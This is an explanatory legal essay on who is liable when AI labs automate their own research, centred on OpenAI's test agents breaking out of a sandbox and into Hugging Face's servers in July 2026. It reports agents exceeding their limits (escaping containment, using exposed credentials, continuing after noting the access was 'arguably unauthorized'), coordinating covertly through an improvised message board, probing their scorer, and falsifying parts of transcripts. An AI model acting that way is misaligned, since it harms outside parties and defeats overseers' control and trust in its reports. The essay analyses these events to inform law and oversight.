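# Who answers when AI labs automate their own research: voluntary promises and legal liability

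## Automated AI research and the ways a lab can be made to answer for it

In automated AI research, AI agents build and test AI models while people set the goals or review the results. An AI agent is a language model with tools (a code editor, a terminal, often a web connection) that can work through a long task without a person giving it each instruction. At the labs, the handful of companies that develop the most capable models, agents now write training code, launch experiments, look for bugs and grade other models' output.

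This research happens on the lab's own computers, often months before customers see anything, and outsiders long had little reason to see it as a danger to them. That changed in July 2026, when agents OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI models. If a lab's research can harm outsiders, someone has to work out what the lab owes them, and whether it owes this by law or only because of its own promises.

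CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, the record of a 2025 expert workshop at Georgetown University, defines "AI R&D automation" more broadly, as any use of AI that accelerates progress in AI research and development. That would include a researcher asking a chatbot to check a formula. The legal problems arise in the narrower cases, where an agent acts and a person finds out afterwards. The most extreme case is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gave that definition in its June 2026 essay *When AI builds itself* and added that "we are not there yet".

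### How far the labs had gone by late 2026

The most cited figure comes from Anthropic itself. In September 2026 the company published an index that rates how automated its research is, using a scale devised by the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close human direction. At AL4, which Anthropic labels "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, and more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. None of the work Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

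Anthropic compiled these figures about itself from internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, the company conceded that no standard method exists for such measurements and that using AI to judge AI-made work carries its own risk. The scale may also explain part of the steep rise. If many tasks sat just below the line between "collaborates" and "leads", a modest improvement in the model could move many of them over it at once.

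The figures on supervision matter more for the legal questions than the headline does. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents are at work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitoring program checks every action before it runs, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or over 21,000. A block doesn't necessarily mean that an agent was doing anything dangerous, because monitors raise false alarms. A separate system reviews the agents' activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for more automated review. About 50 of the most serious cases reach a human. So when a lab says its agents work under human supervision, software does much of the supervising, and a court may one day have to decide whether that is good enough.

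Earlier the same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by its own measurements it now had an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August its research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June the agents' total running time had been less than the time the staff worked. Running time is a poor guide to value. OpenAI also reported that over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention, and that people still set priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system. It next aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

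On 5 November 2026, METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI models, published the results of an 11-week investigation at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR estimated that since October 2025 the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR credited AI with most of the acceleration and found that human researchers were still in control. This is better evidence than a company's blog post, but it is less independent than it looks, because the scores come from Anthropic's own version of a public capability index. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

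Five days later Anthropic made a stronger statement, declaring that it had met the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its safety framework (a lab's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and responding to them). Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that Anthropic meets the threshold when it observes or expects capabilities to improve twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and automation plausibly accounts for the difference. The declaration appeared in an amendment of 10 November to the prospectus for Anthropic's stock-market listing, and was "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress" (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, Anthropic had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the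 threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. Zinner points out that both can be true, since one judgement concerns a single model and the other the expected course of the research.

### Self-responsibility in three senses

The principle of self-responsibility holds that whoever pursues advanced AI capabilities must answer for doing so safely. Hardly anyone disputes it when it is stated this broadly, because "answer for" can mean very different things.

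The claim that a lab must answer for its automated research can be a moral one. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI*, the text of commitments that several AI companies made in 2023, says that developers have a "duty to make sure their products are safe" before releasing them to the public, but it cites no statute for that duty. A company that ignores a purely moral duty deserves blame and may receive it, but nobody can take the company to court on that ground.

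It can also be a voluntary undertaking, whose terms the company sets for itself. The same document lists what the companies agreed to do, such as red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find its weaknesses) and sharing information about dangerous capabilities. The White House described the commitments as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations", and the companies intended to keep them until regulation on substantially the same issues came into force. Most of the commitments concern products. The promises to red-team models and publish safety reports, for example, cover major public releases. Unreleased models appear in one place, a promise to protect their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from hackers and insiders. The list has no separate commitment to protect the world from a model that is still inside the lab.

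The legal sense is the narrowest. Paragraph 8 of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against OpenAI in November 2026, states that AI developers, like any business, "bear the responsibility of doing so safely, transparently, responsibly, and in accordance with law". Only "in accordance with law" names a legal duty outright. A judge can enforce "safely" or "transparently" only if a rule of law has that content, and the sentence is one side's pleading.

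Paragraph 8 also contains the best short argument for the principle. People and organisations that rely on connected computers, the state's lawyers wrote, "should not be forced to take steps and bear the cost" of guarding against AI companies' unsafe experiments. The economic reasoning is that the lab collects the gains from an experiment and can usually prevent an accident most cheaply, so it will run too many risks if strangers pay for the accidents. There are two reasonable objections. First, anyone who puts a server on the internet already has to defend it against attackers, and courts often reduce what a careless victim can recover. Second, some of the riskiest experiments are safety tests, which labs run to find out what a model can do before anyone else does, and liability that deterred labs from testing would be counterproductive. Neither objection excuses a badly secured test, but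 both affect how much care it is reasonable to demand.

### Why research inside a lab is an awkward case

*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organisation that developed it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) uses a wider definition, because this one leaves out models that a lab uses for sensitive work and also sells. The wider definition is more useful for questions of liability, because an agent that escapes from a test does the same damage whether or not the lab also sells a version of it.

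Much of the law on dangerous technology depends on a sale. A buyer is protected by a contract, perhaps a warranty, and product-liability law. When a lab runs an agent for its own research, there is no buyer or outside user, so those protections mostly don't apply. Kwon and Casper attribute the gaps in AI regulation to assumptions that lawmakers carried over from product regulation: that development ends before deployment begins, that risk comes from use outside the company, and that duties start when a product enters the market. The lack of a contract can also hurt the lab, because terms of service often cap damages or send disputes to private arbitration, and they don't bind someone who never accepted them.

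The people such research is likely to hurt are bystanders, who didn't agree to the risk, mostly didn't know of it, and can't avoid it by switching to another supplier. Courts have plenty of experience with claims by bystanders, such as people hit by cars, most of whom had no contract with the driver. But a bystander still has to show that the lab owed a duty of care to people in their position, while a customer can often rely on the contract to establish that duty.

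The lab is also both developer and operator. When a customer misuses a commercial model, the developer and the customer can each blame the other. Inside a lab, one company trains the model, picks its tools, designs the test and reads the logs. It may also run the model without the usual safeguards. Kwon and Casper note that labs often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that internal systems can receive powers no outside customer gets, such as launching training runs. All this makes it easier to say who is responsible and, if the records can be obtained, probably easier to show what the company knew.

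The lab also holds the records. A product on the market leaves traces in user reports, press coverage and independent research. Internal use produces no such signals, as Kwon and Casper observe, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. They contrast this with nuclear plants, where government inspectors work on site. METR had far more access than any ordinary claimant would get, but Anthropic still decided what the public could read. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement that appears in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. That argument has some force, since METR is worried about speed, but it doesn't help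 someone trying to prove a case. In an American lawsuit, each side must hand over relevant documents during discovery, but a claimant normally has to allege enough facts to survive a motion to dismiss before getting the full benefit of it.

### The legal terms, with one example

Suppose a lab tests an agent overnight. The agent gets out of its test environment and wipes the servers of a small web-hosting firm.

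The firm's most obvious claim is negligence. It would have to prove that the lab owed it a duty to take reasonable care, that the lab fell below the standard of care (the precautions a court expects of a reasonable company in the same position), and that this failure caused a loss of a kind the law compensates. If the lab took those precautions, the claim fails, even though the firm's servers were wiped.

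Under strict liability, a lab would be liable for harm it caused even if it had been careful. American courts apply strict liability to only a few categories, chiefly abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting, and the sale of defective products. The lab did not sell the agent, so a product liability claim looks difficult. Whether running a very capable agent is enough like blasting to count as abnormally dangerous is an open question, and a good deal of money may depend on the answer.

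Vicarious liability makes one party, usually an employer, liable for another's wrongs. The doctrine requires a second person who committed the wrong, and software isn't a person in law, so a court might more naturally treat the agent as the lab's tool than as its employee. The engineers who set up the test are employees, so the lab can be vicariously liable for their carelessness.

In the law of civil wrongs, a person intends a result if they want it or know it is practically certain to follow. Hacking laws also typically require intent or knowledge of some kind. It is hard to show what the people at the lab wanted or knew, no matter how persistently the agent targeted those servers.

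Public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with a right or safety that the public shares, as when a factory pollutes a river. Public officials usually bring such claims, and a private claimant generally has to show a special injury. Similarly, standing, the right to bring a suit at all, usually depends on having suffered an injury oneself. The hosting firm has standing, but a campaign group that only fears the next escape may not, unless a statute allows it to sue.

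A court can order damages, an injunction or a civil penalty. Damages compensate the victim. An injunction requires someone to do something or stop doing it, such as testing agents on machines that can reach the internet. A civil penalty is money a defendant pays for breaking the law, without any criminal conviction, and it typically goes to the government regardless of what the victim lost.

### Before harm, after harm, and for what a lab said

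Some duties apply before anything goes wrong. California's frontier AI law, for example, requires developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and submit quarterly summaries of those assessments, as Charnock and colleagues describe. A lab that skips a required summary breaks the law even if none of its agents has misbehaved. Such duties cover only what the legislature anticipated and apply only to the companies it chose to include.

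Negligence law imposes liability after harm. It can apply to AI agents even if no lawmaker foresaw them, but a victim has to prove a loss and the chain of causes that led to it. A judgment for damages may also come too late, because a lab cannot fully pay for a loss that exceeds everything it owns. Public nuisance law can partly prevent harm, because a court can order a company to end a continuing danger before the next person gets hurt.

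A lab can be liable for deception if its statements misled the public or its customers, even if its technology caused no accident. A voluntary promise can therefore acquire legal weight without a new law. In its September post, OpenAI wrote that it would respond to unacceptable safety risks in ways that include slowing or stopping development. A claimant who could show that the company's practice was already different would have some basis for a deception claim.

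A difference of opinion would not be enough to make a lab liable. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its mid-July models were low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. That disagreement is about how to read uncertain evidence, and is far from showing a false statement of fact. Liability also depends on the audience. Once an offering goes ahead, investors in the United States can sue over material misstatements in the registration documents. Since 10 November, those documents have included Anthropic's finding about how fast AI is speeding up the company's own research.

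## The Hugging Face intrusion and the limits of hacking law

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers, though nobody had told them to attack anyone. The American hacking statute fits these facts badly, for reasons that have little to do with how serious the intrusion was. If an OpenAI engineer had broken in to help a model pass a test, prosecutors would have had a fairly ordinary hacking case.

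### The attack and its discovery

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well several of its models could attack software. The test gives an agent real vulnerabilities and checks whether it can exploit them. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the company ran the test with weaker safeguards than its commercial products have, inside sandboxes (isolated virtual computers) that should have kept the agents off the open internet. An unreleased research model did most of what followed, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells, did some of it. OpenAI adds in its technical report that only a few of its staff used the research model and that the company never intended to release it, so its deployment was strictly internal.

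The agents reached the internet through flaws in third-party software that OpenAI ran inside the test environment. They then got into Hugging Face by using login credentials that users had exposed online and exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's systems. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of the company's production servers, gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure and downloaded four private code repositories.

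Hugging Face detected the attack, shut the attacker out and published an account of it before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, before the company knew who the attacker was. The company wrote that an autonomous AI agent system had run the whole campaign, that it had found no tampering with its public models, and that it had reported the incident to law enforcement. OpenAI got in touch the next day, but only as a customer asking about its own data. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's research systems, and on 20 July its investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. OpenAI told Hugging Face that day and publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

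Three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, then spent six days at OpenAI. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files through an improvised message board. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face. The researchers concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked, not to get the test's answers, as early commentary had assumed. Many of the agents had impossible tasks and had already found a way to produce the right answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the attack did not improve their scores.

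A prosecutor would most need to know what the people in charge knew, and when. The review doesn't settle this, and the information available comes almost entirely from OpenAI. The review concentrates on 7 to 13 July and on the agents' behaviour, and it leaves out how OpenAI investigated. OpenAI could redact non-public information, although the researchers say they noted any redaction that was important to their conclusions. They also relied heavily on "often-unreliable AI agents" to read the transcripts, but their figures are good estimates of what the agents under review did.

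### What Hugging Face asked for

On the day of OpenAI's admission, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said his company strongly believed there had been "no malicious intent", according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. By 27 July he had asked OpenAI for the complete records of the agents' activity and for $100 million worth of computing power. *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that OpenAI had agreed to neither request. On 31 July Delangue said that Hugging Face would not take legal action "at this time", according to AFP's report in eNCA, *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*.

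Delangue asked OpenAI for computing power before the promise not to sue. *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) explains that he wanted it so that researchers and developers could build new security tools. Some coverage makes this look like a demand for money that came after the promise. The headline of one Russian-language article, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), translates as "Hugging Face demanded $100 million from OpenAI after AI attack incident", although the article itself describes the request correctly. It also reports that Delangue decided not to sue because Hugging Face, with about 200 staff, had neither the resources nor the desire for a long fight with the largest AI developers. He still called the attack a crime.

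None of this gives OpenAI legal protection. The government can bring criminal charges whatever the victim prefers, and "at this time" leaves room for a civil suit later. The federal hacking statute generally gives a victim two years to sue. Delangue's view that nobody acted maliciously does not rule out a hacking offence, because a person can commit one out of curiosity or a wish to help.

### The elements of the federal statute

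The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal hacking law in the United States. Its central offence is intentionally accessing a "protected computer" without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Anyone who suffers damage or loss from a violation can sue. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, lists five things a civil claimant must prove: that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer, lacked authorisation or exceeded it, obtained information, obtained it from a protected computer, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

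The requirements for information, a protected computer and loss are fairly easy to meet here. The agents copied private code and data. "Protected computer" covers practically any machine connected to the internet. Hugging Face hired outside forensic specialists, rebuilt the compromised machines and replaced its credentials, which very likely cost at least $5,000.

Lack of authorisation looks almost as easy to establish. Some of the credentials were genuine, but a password accidentally left on a public page doesn't come with permission to use it. OpenAI was a Hugging Face customer and could use the public platform, but that gave it no right to run code on Hugging Face's production servers. In reasoning that OpenAI published, one agent wrote, "This is arguably unauthorized."

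Access is harder to establish, because someone has to have done the accessing. On 4 August 2026, three weeks after the attack, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, addressed that problem in *Amazon v. Perplexity* (2026). Perplexity makes an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for the person using it. Amazon told Perplexity to keep the assistant off its site, and when Perplexity didn't, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. The appeals court set it aside. The statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, and the judges read that word as meaning a person. They called the assistant "a tool, not a person" (quoted by Mike Masnick in Techdirt) and took the view that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with its help. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that this was because Perplexity's servers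 never communicated directly with Amazon's and the requests came from the user's own browser.

The ruling that an agent can't break the hacking law may not protect the labs, because the law's definition of "whoever" includes companies and OpenAI had no outside user in the position of Perplexity's customer. OpenAI chose the test, launched the agents and ran them on its own machines, so if the agents were tools, OpenAI is the most natural candidate for the party using them. That is an inference from the decision, and a court could reject it. The judges were reviewing a preliminary order, and they limited the holding to access under the CFAA as applied to this assistant's dealings with Amazon. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) notes that they left tort claims open. The law firm ZwillGen quotes them as finding "little to no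 existing caselaw" on how to allocate responsibility for AI agents. California's hacking statute is broader, but there too the court looked for "the person accessing or causing the access", according to the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026).

### Why the missing intent blocks the obvious charge

If a court accepts that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, the prosecution still has to prove that the access was intentional. The law does not recognise a tool as having intentions, so the intention has to belong to a person.

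People at OpenAI intended their agents to break into test programs on OpenAI's own systems, which was a lawful aim. Nothing made public so far suggests that anyone there chose Hugging Face as a target or knew about the attack while it was happening. OpenAI says the agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed", and prosecutors would need evidence that this is false.

The Justice Department's guidance to its own lawyers makes the problem worse by requiring evidence that the defendant knew, while the access was happening, the facts that made it unauthorised (quoted in Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). The attack ended on 13 July, and OpenAI says it didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face attack until 20 July. Leonard Bailey, a former head of the cybersecurity unit in the department's computer crime section, told Johnson that he wouldn't consider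 a CFAA charge under the current statute.

People who think OpenAI should face charges often cite Robert Morris. In 1988 Morris released a program that copied itself from machine to machine and unintentionally disabled a good part of the early internet. An appeals court upheld his CFAA conviction in 1991. Like an AI model, the program was not a person, and nobody steered it after its release. But Morris had designed it to enter other people's computers. He misjudged how much harm it would do, but he intended the access, and that was enough for a conviction. OpenAI built its sandbox to prevent this kind of access, which is evidence of its intent even though the sandbox was inadequate.

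Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026), a legal briefing on the case, cites a second precedent, *Bowen v. Porsche* (2021), in which car owners complained that a remote software update had damaged their cars. The court found that the owners had adequately alleged intent. The case resembles Morris's more than OpenAI's because Porsche meant to send the update to those cars, even if it didn't mean to harm them.

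### Recklessness

One CFAA provision, section 1030(a)(5)(B), does mention recklessness. The Mondaq briefing suggests that a company could fall under it by running a highly capable hacking model with its safeguards deliberately off and some route to the internet still open. This is a persuasive example of carelessness, but it doesn't fit the statute easily, because the provision covers someone who *intentionally* accesses a computer without authorisation and then *recklessly* causes damage. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the company intended the unauthorised access.

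"Damage" also has a narrow meaning. It covers harm to the integrity or availability of data and systems, which copying a file doesn't cause. The agents did change a private code repository and start their own programs on Hugging Face's infrastructure, so the claim isn't hopeless, but they mostly read and copied data. Masnick gives the lack of serious damage as another reason charges are unlikely.

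Lawyers also disagree about what recklessness would mean here. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told AFP that the company would have to be "substantially certain" that the crime would occur and go ahead anyway. That is a very demanding standard. American criminal law more often requires only that the defendant consciously disregarded a substantial risk, and a lab that switches off a hacking model's safeguards has at least thought about the risk. Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor in Los Angeles, was more open to a case. He told the Associated Press that the Justice Department has statutes it could use against a company that was "reckless in the way that it tests its AI agents", and would have to decide whether to make an example of one (*Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability*, Boston 25 News).

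The Mondaq briefing advises companies to write down every decision to relax a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can defeat a charge of recklessness. But the same document can also support the charge, because it proves that someone had thought of the risk. It protects the company only if the company then took reasonable precautions.

### Carrying on after warnings

OpenAI had warnings before the attack on Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and noticed forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security tool flagged agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, saw that the agents were using a message board, and advised that the run could continue. After an outage on 4 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator control of an internal software server. The responders took the server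 offline, closed the routes they knew about, and restarted the cyber tests on 7 July. The attack on Hugging Face began four days later. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these events as signs that the company missed and failed to act on.

This is bad for OpenAI, but mostly as evidence of carelessness. Knowing that agents have misused a server inside the company is different from knowing that they are inside someone else's. OpenAI says the leaders who handled the July incident didn't understand the significance of the message board, which other staff had seen. American courts disagree about how far a prosecutor may combine what different employees knew and treat it as the company's knowledge. The most awkward fact for OpenAI is that agents had already used other people's exposed credentials on Hugging Face's platform in May, during unrelated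 experiments. If someone at OpenAI saw this at the time and let similar tests continue, the case for knowledge would be much stronger.

Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer at Rimon Law, makes a broader version of the argument. He told Johnson that only the first organisation whose agents did this could plead ignorance. After a second, third or fourth case, a company that runs the same kind of test knows what may happen.

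There are certainly enough cases:

- Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during tests, two of which hadn't noticed. It blamed a misconfiguration that had left test environments connected to the internet. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* puts the later total at four cases.
- Meta also blamed a misconfiguration, after one of its models reached the internet during a test and hacked another company.
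- Google disclosed that its Gemini model had hacked three companies in May.
- OpenAI's agents had turned a German wiki into a covert message board, leaked images belonging to 53 ChatGPT users and broken into a non-public Medicare portal run by the Australian government.

According to SGGP's *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng* (2026), a Vietnamese newspaper report that cites NBC News, California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents. The state also alleges that OpenAI had made only 27 of them public.

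For Kajunju's argument, though, the order of the incidents matters more than their number. Google's happened in May, and Anthropic found its first three by searching old records after OpenAI's admission, so neither company was repeating a failure it had just seen elsewhere. The date is also important in the Medicare case. Mills (2026), in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, places that breach around September, but an unconfirmed chronology puts the breach in June, OpenAI's discovery of it in August and notice to the Australian government on 10 September. If the breach happened in September, OpenAI's agents broke into a government system after the company had published a long report on how to prevent such incidents. If it happened in June, it was another early warning, and the complaint against OpenAI would be about how long it took to tell the victim.

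Even for later incidents, a lab's general knowledge of the risk may not satisfy the statute. A large carmaker is practically certain that some of its cars will kill someone this year, but the law doesn't treat it as having intended those deaths. A lab that runs tens of thousands of agents could likewise be nearly sure that one will eventually escape, without knowing where it will go. Kajunju's argument gets stronger as the prediction gets more specific, for instance if a lab reruns the same test with the same model and the same flaw in its containment.

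### Treating the agent as an employee

The most direct solution would be to extend vicarious liability to AI agents and attribute their conduct, including their apparent awareness, to the company. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing in September that the published reports on OpenAI would read something like an indictment with a confession attached if "AI agent" were replaced with "OpenAI employee". An advocacy group's civil suit relies on the same idea, claiming that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents". OpenAI calls the suit meritless, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026).

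A good argument for this is that a company that replaces a hundred researchers with agents shouldn't escape responsibility for what the researchers would have had to answer for. The comparison with human employees also separates cases that look alike from outside. OpenAI's agents noted that they were going beyond their task and went ahead. Some of Anthropic's models were told in their instructions that everything around them was a simulation, and a human employee told the same would have a decent defence.

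Current law doesn't support it, however. Gabriel Weil of the University of Houston, whom AFP quotes, wrote that OpenAI would be liable if an employee had done this, but that the law treats an agent "very differently, at least for now". Under the Perplexity decision, an agent is a tool, at least in the western states, so it has no guilty intent of its own that could be attributed to the company. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, told the Associated Press that even if an agent "may intentionally be doing something", it would be hard to attribute this to the company.

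The evidence would be shaky too. Nobody has shown that a model's written reasoning is as good a guide to its behaviour as a person's confession is to theirs, even when a line like "arguably unauthorized" reads like an admission. The transcripts can also be inaccurate. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated, though only on a small scale.

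### Careless release and the British statute

Britain has the same gap. *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026), which the London law firm Mishcon de Reya published two days after OpenAI's admission, considers how the Computer Misuse Act 1990 would apply to similar conduct. The basic offence, in section 1, requires a person to intend to secure unauthorised access, and the firm saw no sign of such an intention. Section 3 covers recklessness about impairing a computer, but only if the person knows their actions are unauthorised. As in the American provision, carelessness about the consequences can be enough, but not carelessness about the break-in itself.

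Mishcon de Reya asks whether it should be an offence to release, negligently or recklessly, a system that can cause real harm to other people's computers. The crime would then be the release rather than the later intrusion, so prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone meant to enter Hugging Face's servers. They would only have to show that someone had let a dangerous system run without adequate containment. British law already has a similar offence for drivers, who can go to prison for causing a death by careless driving even if they did not mean to hit anyone.

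It would be hard to decide whom the offence should cover. Security researchers regularly release attack tools, often so that others can test their defences, and ordinary software companies ship products with dangerous flaws. An offence broad enough to cover a leaky sandbox could also cover many of them. It might also deter safety testing, unless lawmakers limited it to containment failures and defined adequate containment.

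### What the authorities have done

According to Mills, no prosecutor had filed criminal charges over the OpenAI intrusions by 13 October 2026. The FBI hadn't announced an investigation when the Associated Press examined the question in September. FBI director Kash Patel had told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would exclude every incident described here. Todd Blanche, the attorney general, was less specific and promised to investigate anyone in AI who violates criminal law.

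On 2 June, before the attack, President Trump signed an executive order directing the attorney general to prioritise CFAA cases against anyone who uses AI to access or damage computers illegally. The order affects how prosecutors spend their time, but it can't make an unintended intrusion illegal, because only Congress can change the elements of the offence.

 

Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have proposed a bill that would extend the CFAA to "AI agent operators". Its effect would depend on the mental state it requires, which Mills does not report. If an operator still had to intend the access, little would change, but if running the agent were enough, a lab could commit a federal crime despite taking every reasonable precaution. Bailey doubts that an amendment would help much, because laws like the CFAA are meant to be neutral about technology.

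Other officials have turned to inquiries and civil law. *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach* (Clough, 2026) reports that members of a Senate subcommittee wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 9 September with questions about the breach. More than a dozen state attorneys general have asked OpenAI to preserve its documents on the incident, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. In November, California filed a civil suit accusing the company of testing risky models in an insecure environment and ignoring the warning signs.

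## What a negligence claim by a breached company would have to prove

Negligence doesn't require intent to harm, so the lack of intent that blocks most hacking charges wouldn't protect a lab from a negligence claim. The claimant would still have to prove a duty, a breach of that duty, causation and a type of loss that courts compensate. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan (2026) argues that under existing American law, negligence is the only kind of tort liability (liability for civil wrongs) that clearly applies to AI developers.

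No victim of the 2026 intrusions is known to have sued for negligence. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reported in late September that a public interest law group had sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. According to Playtech.ro's *OpenAI este dată în judecată după atacul asupra Hugging Face*, the group says it was not itself a victim, and Hugging Face had not brought its own case. Hugging Face still has time to sue, because California generally allows two years for negligence claims over financial loss and three years for claims over property damage.

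### A duty to strangers

American courts start from a broad rule that anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm owes reasonable care to the people it endangers. The victim doesn't need a contract or any earlier contact with the defendant. Courts have applied the rule even where a criminal directly caused the harm. In *United States v. Stevens* (2008), which Ramakrishnan cites, the Florida Supreme Court ruled that a laboratory with anthrax had a duty to guard against someone stealing it and using it to kill a stranger. An AI lab has a weaker excuse when its own agents do the damage, because the harm doesn't depend on a third party's crime.

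Judges sometimes refuse, for policy reasons, to recognise a duty of care. In 2023 the California Supreme Court decided that an employer owed no duty to a worker's wife who said she had caught COVID-19 through his job. The infection was foreseeable, but the court feared the consequences for the community if it allowed such suits. A lab could argue that it too should owe no duty, because liability would discourage safety testing. Its case would be weaker than the employer's because a lab decides where and how it runs a test, while an employer has little control over how a virus spreads in workers' homes.

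The harm also has to be foreseeable, but only in its general type. In July 2026 OpenAI could say that nothing like this had happened before, and Ramakrishnan describes the Hugging Face intrusion as the first known case of its kind, but people in the industry had been discussing this type of harm for some time. Ramakrishnan cites a METR report from May 2026 in which AI companies described models that got round constraints and took "reckless excessive measures" to finish difficult tasks. OpenAI's own warnings in May and June were more specific. Since the company's admission on 21 July, any lab that runs a similar test would find it very hard to call an escape unforeseeable. A general expectation that some agent will eventually get out is probably too vague to support a hacking charge, but it does oblige a company to take care.

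A 2025 California statute also bars a company that developed or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The company can still dispute foreseeability and causation, or argue that the victim was partly responsible for the loss.

### How a jury would judge the lab's precautions

Under California's standard instruction, jurors ask what a reasonably careful person would have done in the defendant's situation. Judge Learned Hand offered a more exact version in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour and sank while the man in charge was ashore. Hand reasoned that an owner is careless to skip a precaution if its burden (B) is less than the probability of an accident (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L), or B < P × L.

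Suppose it would cost a lab $400,000, in equipment and delay, to run a hacking test on machines with no physical connection to the internet, and that an escape by the agents from a connected machine would cost outsiders $30 million on average. A lab with good reason to put the chance of an escape at one in a thousand faces an expected loss of $30,000, so on Hand's test it doesn't have to pay for isolation. After agents have escaped from several similar tests, a reasonable estimate might be one in fifty. The expected loss is then $600,000, so a lab that won't spend the $400,000 is careless.

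A precaution rarely removes the whole risk, so it is better to compare its cost with the part of the risk it removes. If isolation cut the chance of an escape from 2% to 0.5%, it would save $450,000 in expected losses and still be worth the money. Suppose the lab could then pay another $200,000 for staff to watch every run, cutting the chance to 0.2%. That would save only another $90,000 in expected losses, so the lab could decline to hire them without being negligent.

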